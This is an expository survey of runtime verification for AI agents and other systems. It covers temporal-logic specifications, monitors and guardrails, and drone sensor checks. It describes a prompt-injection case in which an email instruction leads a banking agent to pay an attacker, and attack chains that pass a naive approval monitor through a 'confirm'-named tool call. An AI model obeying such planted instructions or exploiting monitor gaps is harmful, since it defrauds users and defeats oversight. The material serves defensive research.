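# Runtime Verification of AI Systems: Checking Logs and Outputs Against Formal Specifications

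## What runtime verification is

Runtime verification checks software by examining what it does while it runs. A program called a monitor compares the record of a system's steps with a rule written in a formal language, which defines exactly which records obey the rule and which break it. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define the field as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The result applies only to the run that was checked.

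Researchers developed runtime verification for conventional programs in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can call outside programs to read mail, move money or edit files, and choose which one to call next.

### A bank agent and its log

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two runs of a banking assistant. In both, the agent makes the same three requests to outside programs: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the normal run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays the supplier's account, whose number appears in the list of past transactions. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The list of past transactions is the same, but the agent sends the money to the attacker's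 account, whose number appears only in the email.

A *tool call* is a request to an outside program, together with its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. An *event* is one recorded step of a system, such as a tool call, a message or a sensor reading, and the sequence of events from one run is a *trace*. A *specification* is a rule in a formal language that separates allowed traces from forbidden ones, such as "no transfer without an earlier approval" for the bank agent. The *monitor* reads the trace and reports a *verdict* of satisfied, violated or not yet decided. A specification φ stands for a set L(φ) of allowed traces, and in the simplest case the monitor checks whether the observed trace w belongs to L(φ).

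A person can do the monitor's work for this rule by hand, tracking only whether an approval has occurred yet. The answer starts as "no", and the first approval changes it to "yes" for the rest of the run. If a transfer occurs while the answer is still "no", the agent has broken the rule. Suppose the bank's software records a customer's consent as a separate event, `approve_payment`. The two logs then go as follows.

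| Step | Log without approval | Verdict | Log with approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` | not yet decided | `read_inbox` | not yet decided |
| 2 | `get_transactions` | not yet decided | `get_transactions` | not yet decided |
| 3 | `send_money` | violated | `approve_payment` | satisfied |
| 4 | | | `send_money` | satisfied |

The log without an approval breaks the rule at its third event, and no later event can change that, because the approval has to come before the transfer. In the log with an approval, "satisfied" appears one step before the transfer, because the rule requires only some earlier approval and no later event can remove one. This makes the rule loose. Once a customer approves a forty-euro invoice, every later transfer to anyone counts as approved. A tighter rule would tie the approval to the payee and the amount, which takes a more expressive specification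 language.

Both runs that Kekatos and colleagues describe contain the three calls and no approval, so the honest payment violates the rule just as the theft does. The verdict shows whether a run broke the rule, not whether it did harm. A monitor can also pass a harmful run. Kekatos and colleagues checked STAC, a public collection of recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. One chain consists of `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Searching and reading are irrelevant to the rule "no deletion without an earlier approval", which leaves an approval followed by a deletion, so the monitor reports no violation even though the chain is an attack. In another chain, the only relevant call is a data export and the log contains no approval, so the monitor reports a violation.

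The monitor raised no alarm over the deletion because of a tool call with "confirm" in its name. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns against this kind of inference because a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence that anyone approved it. In the bank's case, the event `approve_payment` is evidence of approval only if it comes from a source the agent cannot write to, such as the bank's own confirmation page.

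### During the run or afterwards

*Online monitoring* checks events as they occur, while *offline monitoring* checks a stored log. Both can use the same rule and should give the same verdict on the same events. Online monitoring can reveal a violation in time for someone to intervene, whereas offline monitoring usually finds it too late for that.

When the check is offline, the money has already gone by the time the monitor reads the log. The bank can try to reclaim it, repair the agent or rewrite the rule, but, as Ferrando notes, an offline verdict cannot prevent any effect in the run that it judges. Stored logs are useful for research, though, because an agent may act differently each time it runs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs without starting an agent, so they could check the same behaviour against several rules.

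An online verdict can come in time to stop a payment only if the surrounding software holds the call until the verdict is in. Runtime verification by itself only detects violations, and a monitor that receives a copy of each event while the agent carries on may report the violation just after `send_money` has gone through. The designers of Java-MaC, an early monitoring tool for Java programs, accepted that delay on purpose. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, by Kannan, Kim and colleagues, explains that the tool sent its observations to a separate monitor so that the program did not have to stop and wait. Online monitors must also use little time and memory, since they run as part of the live system and cannot reread the whole trace at every step. The monitor for the bank rule needs one bit of memory.

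### Other ways of checking

Testers choose the inputs they use. Before the bank releases its agent, for example, its engineers might write fifty emails, some with planted instructions, and check where the agent sends the money. A runtime monitor instead checks how the agent handles whatever customers and attackers send. The two methods are otherwise closely related. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing, which becomes "testing forever" once the monitor ships inside the finished product. A monitor can also be used within a test to mark each run as a pass or a failure.

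Model checking takes a mathematical model of the system and checks whether every possible behaviour of that model obeys the rule. A positive result is much stronger than anything a monitor can deliver, but it takes more computation. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two methods for finite automata, the simple machines to which both reduce their problems. Deciding whether all of one automaton's traces are also traces of another is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. Checking whether an automaton accepts a single given trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, and efficient algorithms exist. For an AI agent, the larger obstacle is writing the model. An engineer can write a faithful one for a lift controller, but hardly for an agent whose next step depends on a neural network and on a stranger's email. According to Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a rough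 model may include executions that could never happen in reality, which would make a verdict over all of them misleading.

Anomaly detection flags unusual behavior, which is often permitted. A customer's first payment to a new landlord, for example, differs from their payment history but breaks no rule. Anomaly detection can also miss violations that happen often. If an agent skips a required approval every day, skipping soon becomes normal in its logs, and a detector trained on those logs would not flag it.

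A dashboard that displays transfers per hour contains no rule, so it produces no verdict and leaves the judgement to the viewer. *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) makes the same distinction, using "monitoring" for only observing behaviour and "verification" for checking correctness with respect to some property. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, however, researchers do not agree on how runtime verification differs from runtime monitoring, and some reserve "monitoring" for methods that interact with the system.

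For AI agents, the most common alternative to runtime verification is probably to have a second language model read the log and assess it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies such judges as verification without a formal prover and puts runtime monitoring in a separate category. A judge model's answer to whether the agent paid without earlier approval can vary with the wording of the question and the version of the model, because no formal definition fixes the meaning of "earlier". A formula in temporal logic, a logic of order in time, has formally defined semantics, so two correct monitors checking the same formula must agree on every trace. Kekatos and colleagues confirmed this on the STAC chains, where three monitoring programs (MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu) flagged exactly the same ones.

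A formula's fixed meaning covers how events combine and in what order they occur. A formula can't help determine whether an email misleads its reader, because that depends on the email's content. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses a language model to label the events and a formal procedure to reason about their order. In the paper's experiments, judge models were worse than the formal procedure at reasoning about order.

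A programmer can write the bank rule in three lines of ordinary code, and Kekatos and colleagues grant that a rule engine with memory could perform even their more elaborate checks. They argue for a formal language because it makes the checks easier to maintain. Programmers rewrite ordinary code for each application, and auditors find it hard to read, whereas a formula states the policy once and an existing monitor runs it. This matters much more for a bank with two hundred rules than for a bank with one.

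### Why AI systems invite it, and the price

Language models are hard to verify before release because their internal reasoning is opaque, their behaviour is not deterministic, and developers keep updating them (Ferrando, 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*). A monitor avoids these obstacles because it can treat the system as a black box, without knowing how it arrived at an action.

Alamdari and colleagues define an AI system as a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs so far and returns the next output. This treats the system as a black box, because the definition leaves out source code, weights and architecture. Many firms that put a language model into a product have the same limited view, since they often lack expertise in AI and see only the inputs and outputs. Alamdari and colleagues give a sample rule for a finance application that is close to the bank agent's: no transaction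 above $10,000 without human authorisation. A compliance officer can check a log against that rule without knowing anything about neural networks.

Another reason is that an attack can be visible only in the history of calls. In the attacked banking run, each call is ordinary on its own, and the last one is wrong only in light of the calls before it. A filter that inspects one call at a time lacks that history. Conventional software has such problems too. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart described software services that act as autonomous agents under contract, and considered such systems next to impossible to analyse before they run.

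*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, describes runtime verification as giving very precise information about the observed run but limited coverage of other runs. Even if ten thousand runs of the bank agent pass the monitor's checks, this does not prove that the next one will. The passing runs may count as statistical evidence as long as future emails resemble past ones, but an attacker tries to make them different. A repeated pattern in the log also does not prove that the system can repeat it forever. A recurring state would prove this in a complete finite model, but a monitor usually observes only a few of the system's variables, so two moments that look identical in the log may differ in the variables it does not record.

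For each payment a bank's agent makes, a monitor can check whether the log contains an earlier approval, even if the payment is of a kind that no tester thought to try. This does not establish before release that the agent will never pay without approval.

### Origins

The formal languages came first. In the 1970s computer scientists mostly thought of a correct program as one that starts, computes a function of its input and stops. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this ignored operating systems and similar programs, which are meant to run indefinitely and whose correctness depends on how they behave over time. He singled out two kinds of property. Invariance means that something holds throughout the execution. Eventuality means that one situation is sure to lead to another, as when an operating system eventually grants every request. He adapted an existing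 logic of tenses to reason about such properties. The bank rule is an invariance in his sense, since it requires that at every moment of the run, either the agent is making no transfer or an approval has already been given.

Pnueli wanted to prove properties of programs. Twenty years later, the Monitoring and Checking project (MaC), which ran from 1997 to 2002, checked individual runs instead. As Kannan and colleagues recall, its members found it difficult to verify safety and security properties in advance, while monitoring at run time looked practical but had no formal framework. They took their notion of correctness from model checking, which uses temporal logics. They also drew on an older technique, program checking, which relies on the observation that checking a result often takes less computation than producing it. Their first papers appeared in 1998 and 1999, and they presented Java-MaC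 at the first workshop on runtime verification in 2001. The framework used one language to define events in terms of a program's variables and method calls, and another to state rules about those events. People who monitor AI agents also have to define events and state rules about them, but they work with free text instead of Java variables.

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built monitors in the same years. In *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues mention several of their own algorithms for checking rules about the past and the future, along with the MaC logic and a commercial tool, Temporal Rover. They saw uses for monitors in evaluating test runs and in live operation, where a monitor might steer a program back to a safe state. By then almost every tool had its own specification language, so they developed EAGLE, a small framework in which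 users could define most of these logics themselves, including rules with time limits and rules that compare data from different moments of a run.

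## Rules about the order, timing and data of events

The bank's rule that no transfer may go out without an earlier approval concerns the order of events. Some useful rules are simpler and concern only one call at a time. Others also involve clock times, account numbers or running totals. The specification language determines which of these rules a monitor can check. A larger language is harder to read and analyse, so there is good reason to use the smallest one that can state the rule.

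### Checks on a single call

Suppose the bank forbids its agent to send more than $10,000 in one transfer. To check this, the monitor needs only the pending call and its arguments:

`send_money → amount ≤ 10,000`

The arrow means "if … then", so the condition holds at every step where the agent sends no money. The two parts of the condition are *propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine propositions into longer conditions. An allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use, is also a check on a single call.

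Guardrails are software that decides whether an agent's proposed call may proceed. According to Kekatos and colleagues, most guardrails for AI agents apply rules that check the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where such rules fail. A user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. An allowlist has to permit both, which lets the agent send any amount to any account. Limits on the arguments don't solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the list of transactions. A rule for this task has to refer to that earlier event.

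### Order

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Pnueli's work, treats a trace as a sequence of steps and records which propositions are true at each one. Alamdari and colleagues build its formulas from propositions, the symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨, and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). For a trace σ and a step i:

- a proposition p holds at i if p is true at step i of σ;
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at step i + 1;
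- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The operator F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step from the current one on. Putting G in front applies the limit on single transfers to the whole run: `G(send_money → amount ≤ 10,000)`. Alamdari and colleagues also want to express rules such as "every valid invoice must eventually be paid", which becomes `G(invoice → F paid)`. This formula sets no deadline, so an agent complies whether it pays at once or months later.

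"Until" in LTL is stronger than "until" in English because it requires the second event to occur. One sample rule for a shop is that the agent must not ship a product until after payment. A word-for-word translation gives `¬ship U paid`, but a run where the customer abandons the order without paying and the agent ships nothing violates this formula. The intended rule is `(¬ship U paid) ∨ G ¬ship`, which also accepts runs where the agent never ships. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a sample refund rule with the stronger meaning. It forbids refunds before an approval and requires an approval to occur, so a session with neither would fail.

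The definitions above assume an infinite trace because they come from the study of programs that run forever. An agent's session ends, so Xiao and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which F means "before the session ends". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does the same. One of its rules, `G(search → F cite)`, requires a citation after every search, so a session breaks the rule if it ends with no citation after the last search.

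The bank rule looks backwards from the transfer, so it is easier to write with operators for the past:

- Y φ ("previously") holds at i if there is a step i − 1 and φ holds there;
- φ S ψ ("since") holds at i if ψ holds at some step j ≤ i, and φ holds at every step after j up to and including i;
- O φ ("once") stands for true S φ, so it holds if φ holds now or held at any earlier step.

The rule is then `G(send_money → O approved)`. It allows the same traces as `(¬send_money U approved) ∨ G ¬send_money`, but is closer to how a compliance officer would state it. A monitor can also evaluate the part inside the brackets at each step from events that have already happened. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each tool call before it runs, using only these three past operators.

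With O alone, an approval lasts forever, even if the customer withdraws it. The since operator can take the withdrawal into account:

`G(send_money → (¬revoked S approved))`

Suppose a customer approves a payment and then revokes the approval, but the agent still sends the money. At the transfer, `O approved` is true because there was an approval, but `¬revoked S approved` is false because a revocation came after it. Kekatos and colleagues use the same pattern in a smart-building rule that allows a setpoint above 28 only if maintenance mode has been switched on and not switched off since.

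Since can also stop one approval from covering every later transfer:

`G(send_money → Y(¬send_money S approved))`

This formula requires an approval before each transfer, with no other transfer in between. If the log contains one approval followed by two transfers, the second transfer breaks the rule. But the formula is too strict when the customer approves two transfers in a row and the agent then makes both. The second transfer counts as a violation because the first one comes between it and the approvals. To match each transfer with its own approval, the rule has to distinguish the approvals by their data.

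### Time limits

LTL orders events but doesn't measure the time between them, so an approval from last year satisfies `O approved` just as one from this morning does. Metric temporal logic gives every event a timestamp and adds time intervals to the operators. The timed form of "once", `O[a,b] φ`, holds at a step if φ held at that step or an earlier one, between a and b time units ago. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) derives this operator and a timed "always in the past" from a "since" operator with an interval.

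Kekatos and colleagues apply this to the export of data, which requires the consent of the person concerned within the last 24 hours:

`G(export → O[0,24] consent)`

They ran the rule on a short log with timestamps in hours.

| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | | |
| 12 | export | 12 hours | allowed |
| 48 | export | 48 hours | violation |
| 50 | consent | | |
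| 60 | export | 10 hours | allowed |

The three exports differ only in their timing. If the rule is read as one formula about the whole run, it becomes permanently false at hour 48. MonPoly, the monitoring program in this study, instead reports each moment when the condition fails, so it raises no alarm for the export at hour 60, when the condition holds.

The formula doesn't quite match the paper's description, which requires a consent "less than 24 h old". The interval [0,24] includes its endpoint, so an export exactly 24 hours after the consent would pass. This could easily happen if timestamps are in whole hours. The half-open interval [0,24) would exclude this case.

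Kekatos and colleagues wrote this log themselves because the public collections of agent runs they studied contain no timestamps. The example shows that elapsed time alone can change the verdict on the same action. It doesn't measure how often agents act on stale consent.

Some rules measure recency by counting events, such as "an approval within the last six events". The result depends on which events reach the monitor. Suppose an agent that repairs servers receives an approval, takes ten diagnostic readings and then makes the repair. If the monitor counts the readings, the approval is too old. If an earlier filter drops them as irrelevant, the approval comes directly before the repair, and the repair satisfies the rule. Filtering can make the monitor faster, but Ferrando warns that changing the filter can change the meaning of a rule. Limits set in clock time avoid this problem as long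 as the remaining events keep their original timestamps.

The meaning of the next-step operator also depends on what counts as a step. Xiao and colleagues count each action by the agent as one step and don't count a tool's reply as a separate step. A rule such as `G(refund → X confirm)` therefore requires the agent's next action after a refund to be a confirmation. If replies were also steps, the step after a refund would usually be the refund tool's reply, and an agent would break the rule even if its next action was a confirmation.

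### Data

The approval rule flags both of the bank agent's runs, the legitimate payment and the theft. The runs differ only in where the agent gets the payee's account number. It comes from the list of past transactions in the legitimate run and from the text of an email in the attacked one.

Kekatos and colleagues state a rule about this difference in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds data to the operators for order and time. Propositions can now have arguments, as in `transfer(p)` for a transfer to account p. The quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") range over the values of such variables. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) explains that each event acts as a small database, which the formula queries. Whether a formula holds at a step now depends on the values of its variables as well, and ∀p φ holds if φ holds for every possible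 value of p. The payee rule is:

`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

An account becomes a known payee when its number appears in a sender or recipient field, such as those in the list of past transactions. A number in the text of an email doesn't count.

| Step | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | supplier's invoice | email with a planted instruction |
| `get_transactions` | `known_payee(supplier)` | `known_payee(supplier)` |
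| `send_money` | `transfer(supplier)` | `transfer(attacker)` |
| Result | allowed | violation |

The variable p links the two parts of the rule, so the account that receives the money must be the same one that appeared earlier. The attacked run also contains a known payee, but the money goes to a different account. The rule has drawbacks, because an honest first payment to a new supplier violates it and a transfer of any size to an existing supplier satisfies it.

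Kekatos and colleagues write the rule for MonPoly as a description of a violation: `transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)`. The monitor looks for values of p that satisfy this formula, so it can report the suspicious account. On its own, `¬O known_payee(p)` would have an infinite answer, because infinitely many account numbers have never appeared in the log. Adding `transfer(p)` limits the search to accounts that receive money at the current step. Formulas whose structure guarantees finite answers in this way are called safe-range, and the rules in the study have this form.

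Without variables, the bank would need separate propositions and a separate formula for each account. This would work for three accounts, but the agent may come across any account number in the world. There are two ways to stay closer to ordinary LTL:

- Elkoussy and Perez collect the values that occur in a trace and check the rule for each of them in turn. They use this to test whether every file path, identifier or number in an agent's answer appeared in the output of some tool. If not, the model may have answered from memory.
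- Xiao and colleagues store a value under a name, compare later arguments with it, and pass only the result, true or false, to the logic. This is enough for a rule such as "the payee must be the account in the current approval", which has one value to remember.

Variables also fix the loose approval rule. The bank can require an approval from the last 24 hours for the same payee p and amount a:

`G ∀p ∀a (send_money(p, a) → O[0,24] approved(p, a))`

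An approval of forty euros for a supplier no longer covers four hundred euros, or forty euros to someone else. If each approval also has an identifier k, which the transfer must quote, the rule can limit it to a single use:

`G ∀k (send_money(k) → (O approved(k) ∧ ¬Y O send_money(k)))`

This requires an approval with that identifier that no earlier transfer has used. Two approvals in a row can now cover two payments. LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, similarly ties a customer's confirmation to one exact proposal and accepts it only once.

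Rule writers can easily leave out an argument that a proposition needs. In one record that Kekatos and colleagues checked, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without anyone's consent. Their rule flags this and would raise no alarm if consent had come first. But the proposition `consent()` has no arguments, so consent to something else, such as a change to the heating, would also prevent the alarm.

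### Counts and sums

Some rules limit how often something may happen. In another example by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may send a device no more than two commands within six hours. MonPoly has an operator for counting, and the condition for a violation is:

`(c ← CNT s; d (O[0,6] actuate(d, s))) ∧ c ≥ 3`

Here `actuate(d, s)` is a command to device d with serial number s. For each device, the formula counts the serial numbers from the last six hours, stores the result in c, and reports a violation if c is three or more. Without serial numbers, three commands to device 7 would count as one, because each would record only that device 7 received a command.

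| Hour of command | Commands in the last six hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | allowed |
| 2 | 2 | allowed |
| 5 | 3 | violation |
| 30 | 1 | allowed |
| 33 | 2 | allowed |
| 40 | 1 | allowed |

MFOTL can express this rule without a counting operator, by requiring that the window never contain three commands with different serial numbers. For a limit of one hundred commands, the formula would need 101 variables.

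Totals are harder to express, because no fixed number of variables can add up an arbitrary number of transfers. The bank needs them because an agent that sends $9,000 nine times moves $81,000 without breaking the limit of $10,000 per transfer. One of the sample rules from Alamdari and colleagues forbids transactions above an account's daily limit, and a monitor has to add up the day's transfers to check it. MonPoly can compute sums, averages, minimums and maximums as well as counts.

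Xiao and colleagues keep the arithmetic outside the logic. Their monitor updates a set of counters after each event, compares them with the limits, and passes the logic a true or false result. This keeps the formulas small and works well for totals over a whole session, such as the number of refunds so far. Counting over a six-hour window is harder, because the monitor also has to subtract old commands as they leave the window.

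MFOTL can't express every rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) deals with agents in military staff work, where rules about where a record may travel can depend on whether one place lies inside another. A room may lie in a building, the building in a base, and the base in a restricted zone. A first-order formula can follow a fixed number of these links, but it can't in general cover chains of every length, and here the links may also change during the run. The paper therefore gives these rules a separate monitor. Numerical signals such as speed and distance also have their own logic.

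### Whether a monitor needs temporal logic

As with the approval rule, a programmer could write nearly all of these checks in ordinary code instead of as formulas. The program would have to store the known accounts for the payee rule, the time of the latest consent for the consent rule, and the last six hours' commands for the device rule.

Tiffany and colleagues chose regular expressions over temporal logic for their system, Sapien. For each task, a language model writes a new policy, in which a regular expression describes the permitted sequences of tool calls and Python functions check the arguments. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy allows a payment only after the agent has read the list of invoices, and only to Acme for an amount on that list. Formal languages often restrict how rules may compare data so that software can analyse the rules in advance. Sapien checks its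 conditions only while the agent runs, so it does not need those restrictions and can use the language model's skill at writing Python.

The case for a formal language therefore depends partly on whether anyone will analyse the rules in advance. Xiao and colleagues check whether any session could satisfy all of their rules. Their refund rule requires an approval to occur, so it conflicts with any rule that forbids the approval call. The software reports the smallest sets of rules that conflict, which would be tedious to find by hand among two hundred rules. The check can miss conflicts that arise only in some sessions. If one rule requires the event directly after each refund to be a confirmation and another requires it to be a log entry, no agent can make a refund and obey both. But a session without refunds satisfies both rules, so the check would find no conflict.

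A formal definition also lets developers prove that a monitor is correct. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, LeanGuard's decisions agree with the definition of its temporal logic. To prove a handwritten check correct, developers would first have to specify separately what it is supposed to do.

These advantages come from having a formal definition, which other languages besides temporal logic also have. *NOMOS* (2026) describes earlier work that translates instructions for agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar's analyser can find rules that conflict or have no effect. Temporal logic adds a direct way to express order, including duties the agent has yet to fulfil. Xiao and colleagues make this point about another system, FORGE, which uses the database language Datalog without temporal operators. FORGE's policies can require that something happened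 earlier, but not that the agent follow a refund with a confirmation.

Separate, formal rules are also useful because they can be reused. Xiao and colleagues applied the same set of rules to recorded runs of 23 different models. Elkoussy and Perez used their rules to score finished runs, to block calls and to train a small model. Training raised the model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points. The improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone, because compliance made up only half of the training reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution.

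Formulas are plausibly easier to audit than ordinary code, but the evidence is modest. The 2017 paper on event processing reports that MFOTL queries were easier to maintain than equivalent MySQL queries, which were much longer. The advantage over a short Python function would be smaller. The 24-hour consent rule shows how a formula can help an auditor. The formula's interval includes the endpoint although the rule's description doesn't, and a reviewer can see this mistake in the formula itself. In a program, the same choice might depend on a single `<=` somewhere in the code that handles timestamps.

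A plain list of rules is enough when each rule concerns only the pending call or the current state of an account. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies, where it stopped 1,702 calls by five models. Earlier events mattered in a substantial share of these cases, but far from all. In 411 cases, a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer, was missing or out of order, although 164 of these broke only rules that were stricter than the original policy. In 338 cases, the call would have made a change without the customer's confirmation. In 551 cases, the call was invalid, for instance because the tool didn't exist or an argument was missing, and a check that keeps no record of earlier events can catch those. A call could fall into several of these groups.

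A rule list is also enough when the log lacks the events a temporal rule refers to. If no approval is recorded, `O approved` is always false, and `G(send_money → O approved)` becomes `G ¬send_money`, a ban on transfers. Kekatos and colleagues found that their general approval rules behaved this way on most of the runs they studied, and they concede that a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

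A rule with memory has more earlier events to draw on in longer tasks. Tiffany and colleagues compared their policies with allowlists, assuming that an attacker controls the agent completely. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy left no way to carry it out. On AgentDojo, a collection of mostly short tasks, allowlists blocked 83 to 87% of attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien blocked 93 to 95%. On Toolathlon, where tasks can take dozens of steps, allowlists blocked 32% and Sapien 65%. The gap is wider on Toolathlon partly because the tasks are longer and partly because of the attacks used. Toolathlon comes without attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own and aimed them at tools that the user's task requires, which an allowlist has to permit. An allowlist for the bank agent would likewise have to permit sending money, since that is the agent's job.

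One system can use several kinds of rule. Ferrando describes an agent that responds to computer failures. A temporal monitor checks that the agent has an approval and a recent backup before it changes anything, and an ordinary program checks the content and destination of the report the agent sends afterwards. When he removed either one in an experiment, the other could not enforce all the requirements.

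## Rules about quantities and about many runs

A rule about a quantity can be satisfied by a wide or narrow margin, unlike a rule that a payment must have an approval. If a car must keep more than 5 m from the vehicle ahead, gaps of 50 m and 5.1 m both satisfy the rule, but an engineer would want to know about the 5.1 m gap. Rules for vehicles, drones and robots often concern such quantities, which may come from a sensor or from a neural network that interprets camera images. Other rules concern quantities that must be calculated from many runs, such as the share of loan applications a bank accepts from each of two groups.

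### Distance from a violation

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators of LTL and applies them to numerical signals. Temporal logics for real time usually give only yes-or-no verdicts. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that researchers removed this limitation for STL by adding *robustness*, a number that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

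A basic condition in STL has the form f(x(t)) > 0, where x(t) is the signal at time t. "The distance d is above 5 m" becomes d(t) − 5 > 0. The robustness ρ of a longer formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

- ρ(f(x) > 0, t) = f(x(t));
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t);
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and for φ ∨ ψ it is the larger;
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for any t′ from t + a to t + b, and for F[a,b] φ it is the largest.

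For φ U[a,b] ψ, the score of each time t′ in the interval is the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and all values of ρ(φ, ·) from t up to t′. The robustness at t is the largest of these scores.

Suppose a car measures its distance once per second, and the rule is `G[0,2](d > 5)`.

| Second | Distance | Margin over 5 m | Smallest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 1 | 7 m | 2 m | 2 m |
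| 2 | 5.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

The robustness is 0.5, so the car obeyed the rule with half a metre to spare. If the last reading were 4.2 m, the robustness would be −0.8, and a negative value means a violation. Robustness also measures how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If every reading is off by less than half a metre, the car really was more than 5 m away at all three moments. A shrinking margin can also be an early warning.

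Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, gives a similar example from aviation, where a monitor might report that an aircraft is 200 feet away from a 400-foot altitude requirement. She points out that a monitor must judge continuous quantities from separate readings. If the car's distance can change by up to 4 m per second, it could have dropped to 4.25 m between the readings of 7 m and 5.5 m and then recovered, even though the robustness over the readings is 0.5. To rule out such a drop, the engineer would have to measure more often or require a larger margin.

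Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule mixes units. If a car has 0.5 m to spare on distance and 0.2 m/s to spare on speed, the rule for ∧ gives 0.2, even though metres and metres per second can't be compared directly. Engineers have to choose a scale for each quantity first, and the result depends on that choice. The minimum also doesn't measure duration. A car whose distance drops to 5.5 m once gets the same 0.5 as one that stays at 5.5 m for an hour.

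### Running values

*Stream-based languages* let engineers define running values, such as averages and totals, and set limits on them. In one such language, RTLola, input streams carry the readings, output streams compute new values from them, and conditions called triggers raise alarms. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an output stream computes a drone's average altitude over the last 60 seconds, updated every second, and the trigger is `average_alt > 300.0`. A drone that spends 30 seconds at an altitude of 270 and the next 30 at 320 averages 295 and causes no alarm, although it would have broken a limit of 300 on each reading for half a minute.

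This output stream runs on a clock, so the monitor computes it even if no reading arrives. The monitor can therefore detect when a sensor stops sending data, which a monitor that only reacts to new readings cannot do. For example, one rule in the 2020 study raises an alarm if the GPS module has delivered fewer than ten updates in the last three seconds.

Copilot translates its rules into C programs that use constant memory and time, which suits small on-board computers. R2U2 also reads streams of sensor data, but its rules are in a temporal logic close to STL, and it runs on separate hardware.

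Baumeister and colleagues built the 2020 monitor for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center that can carry 85 kg. It checks whether sensor values are plausible, whether different sensors agree, and whether the helicopter has crossed any of the twelve sides of its permitted area. The monitor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so it shares neither processor nor memory with the flight control. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes an earlier monitor for the same family of aircraft that lacked this hardware separation. The 2020 monitor gets its data from the helicopter's logger, which had spare capacity.

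None of the three sets of rules needs more than 600 bytes of memory. With any of them, the monitor draws at most 156 milliwatts when idle and about 2.1 watts at its peak. A Raspberry Pi 4B, a small general-purpose computer, draws 2.7 watts when idle and 6.4 at its peak. The monitor's figures come from the chip's design software, so they are estimates, not measurements in flight. They are still useful because engineers need to know before take-off that the monitor can't run out of memory.

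The 2024 study followed monitors through the development of electric aircraft at Volocopter, a German manufacturer. The engineers first ran a monitor on stored logs, then with a simulated aircraft, then on the real hardware with simulated or replayed flights, and finally in test flights of a cargo drone. Not every monitor was used in flight. The rules stayed the same between stages, but the data came in a different form each time, such as CSV files for the logs and a custom network protocol in flight. The team therefore put all the conversion into a separate layer. If they had changed the rules after the log analysis, they would have lost the evidence from that stage that the rules were correct.

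### Perception without ground truth

The car's distance rule assumes that the distance is roughly right. If a neural network estimates it from camera images, the network itself may need a monitor. For each image, or frame, a pedestrian detector reports which people it has found and where. A person in the middle of the picture can't leave it within a twentieth of a second, so a detected pedestrian should not vanish between frames:

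`G ∀p (pedestrian(p) ∧ ¬leaving(p) → X pedestrian(p))`

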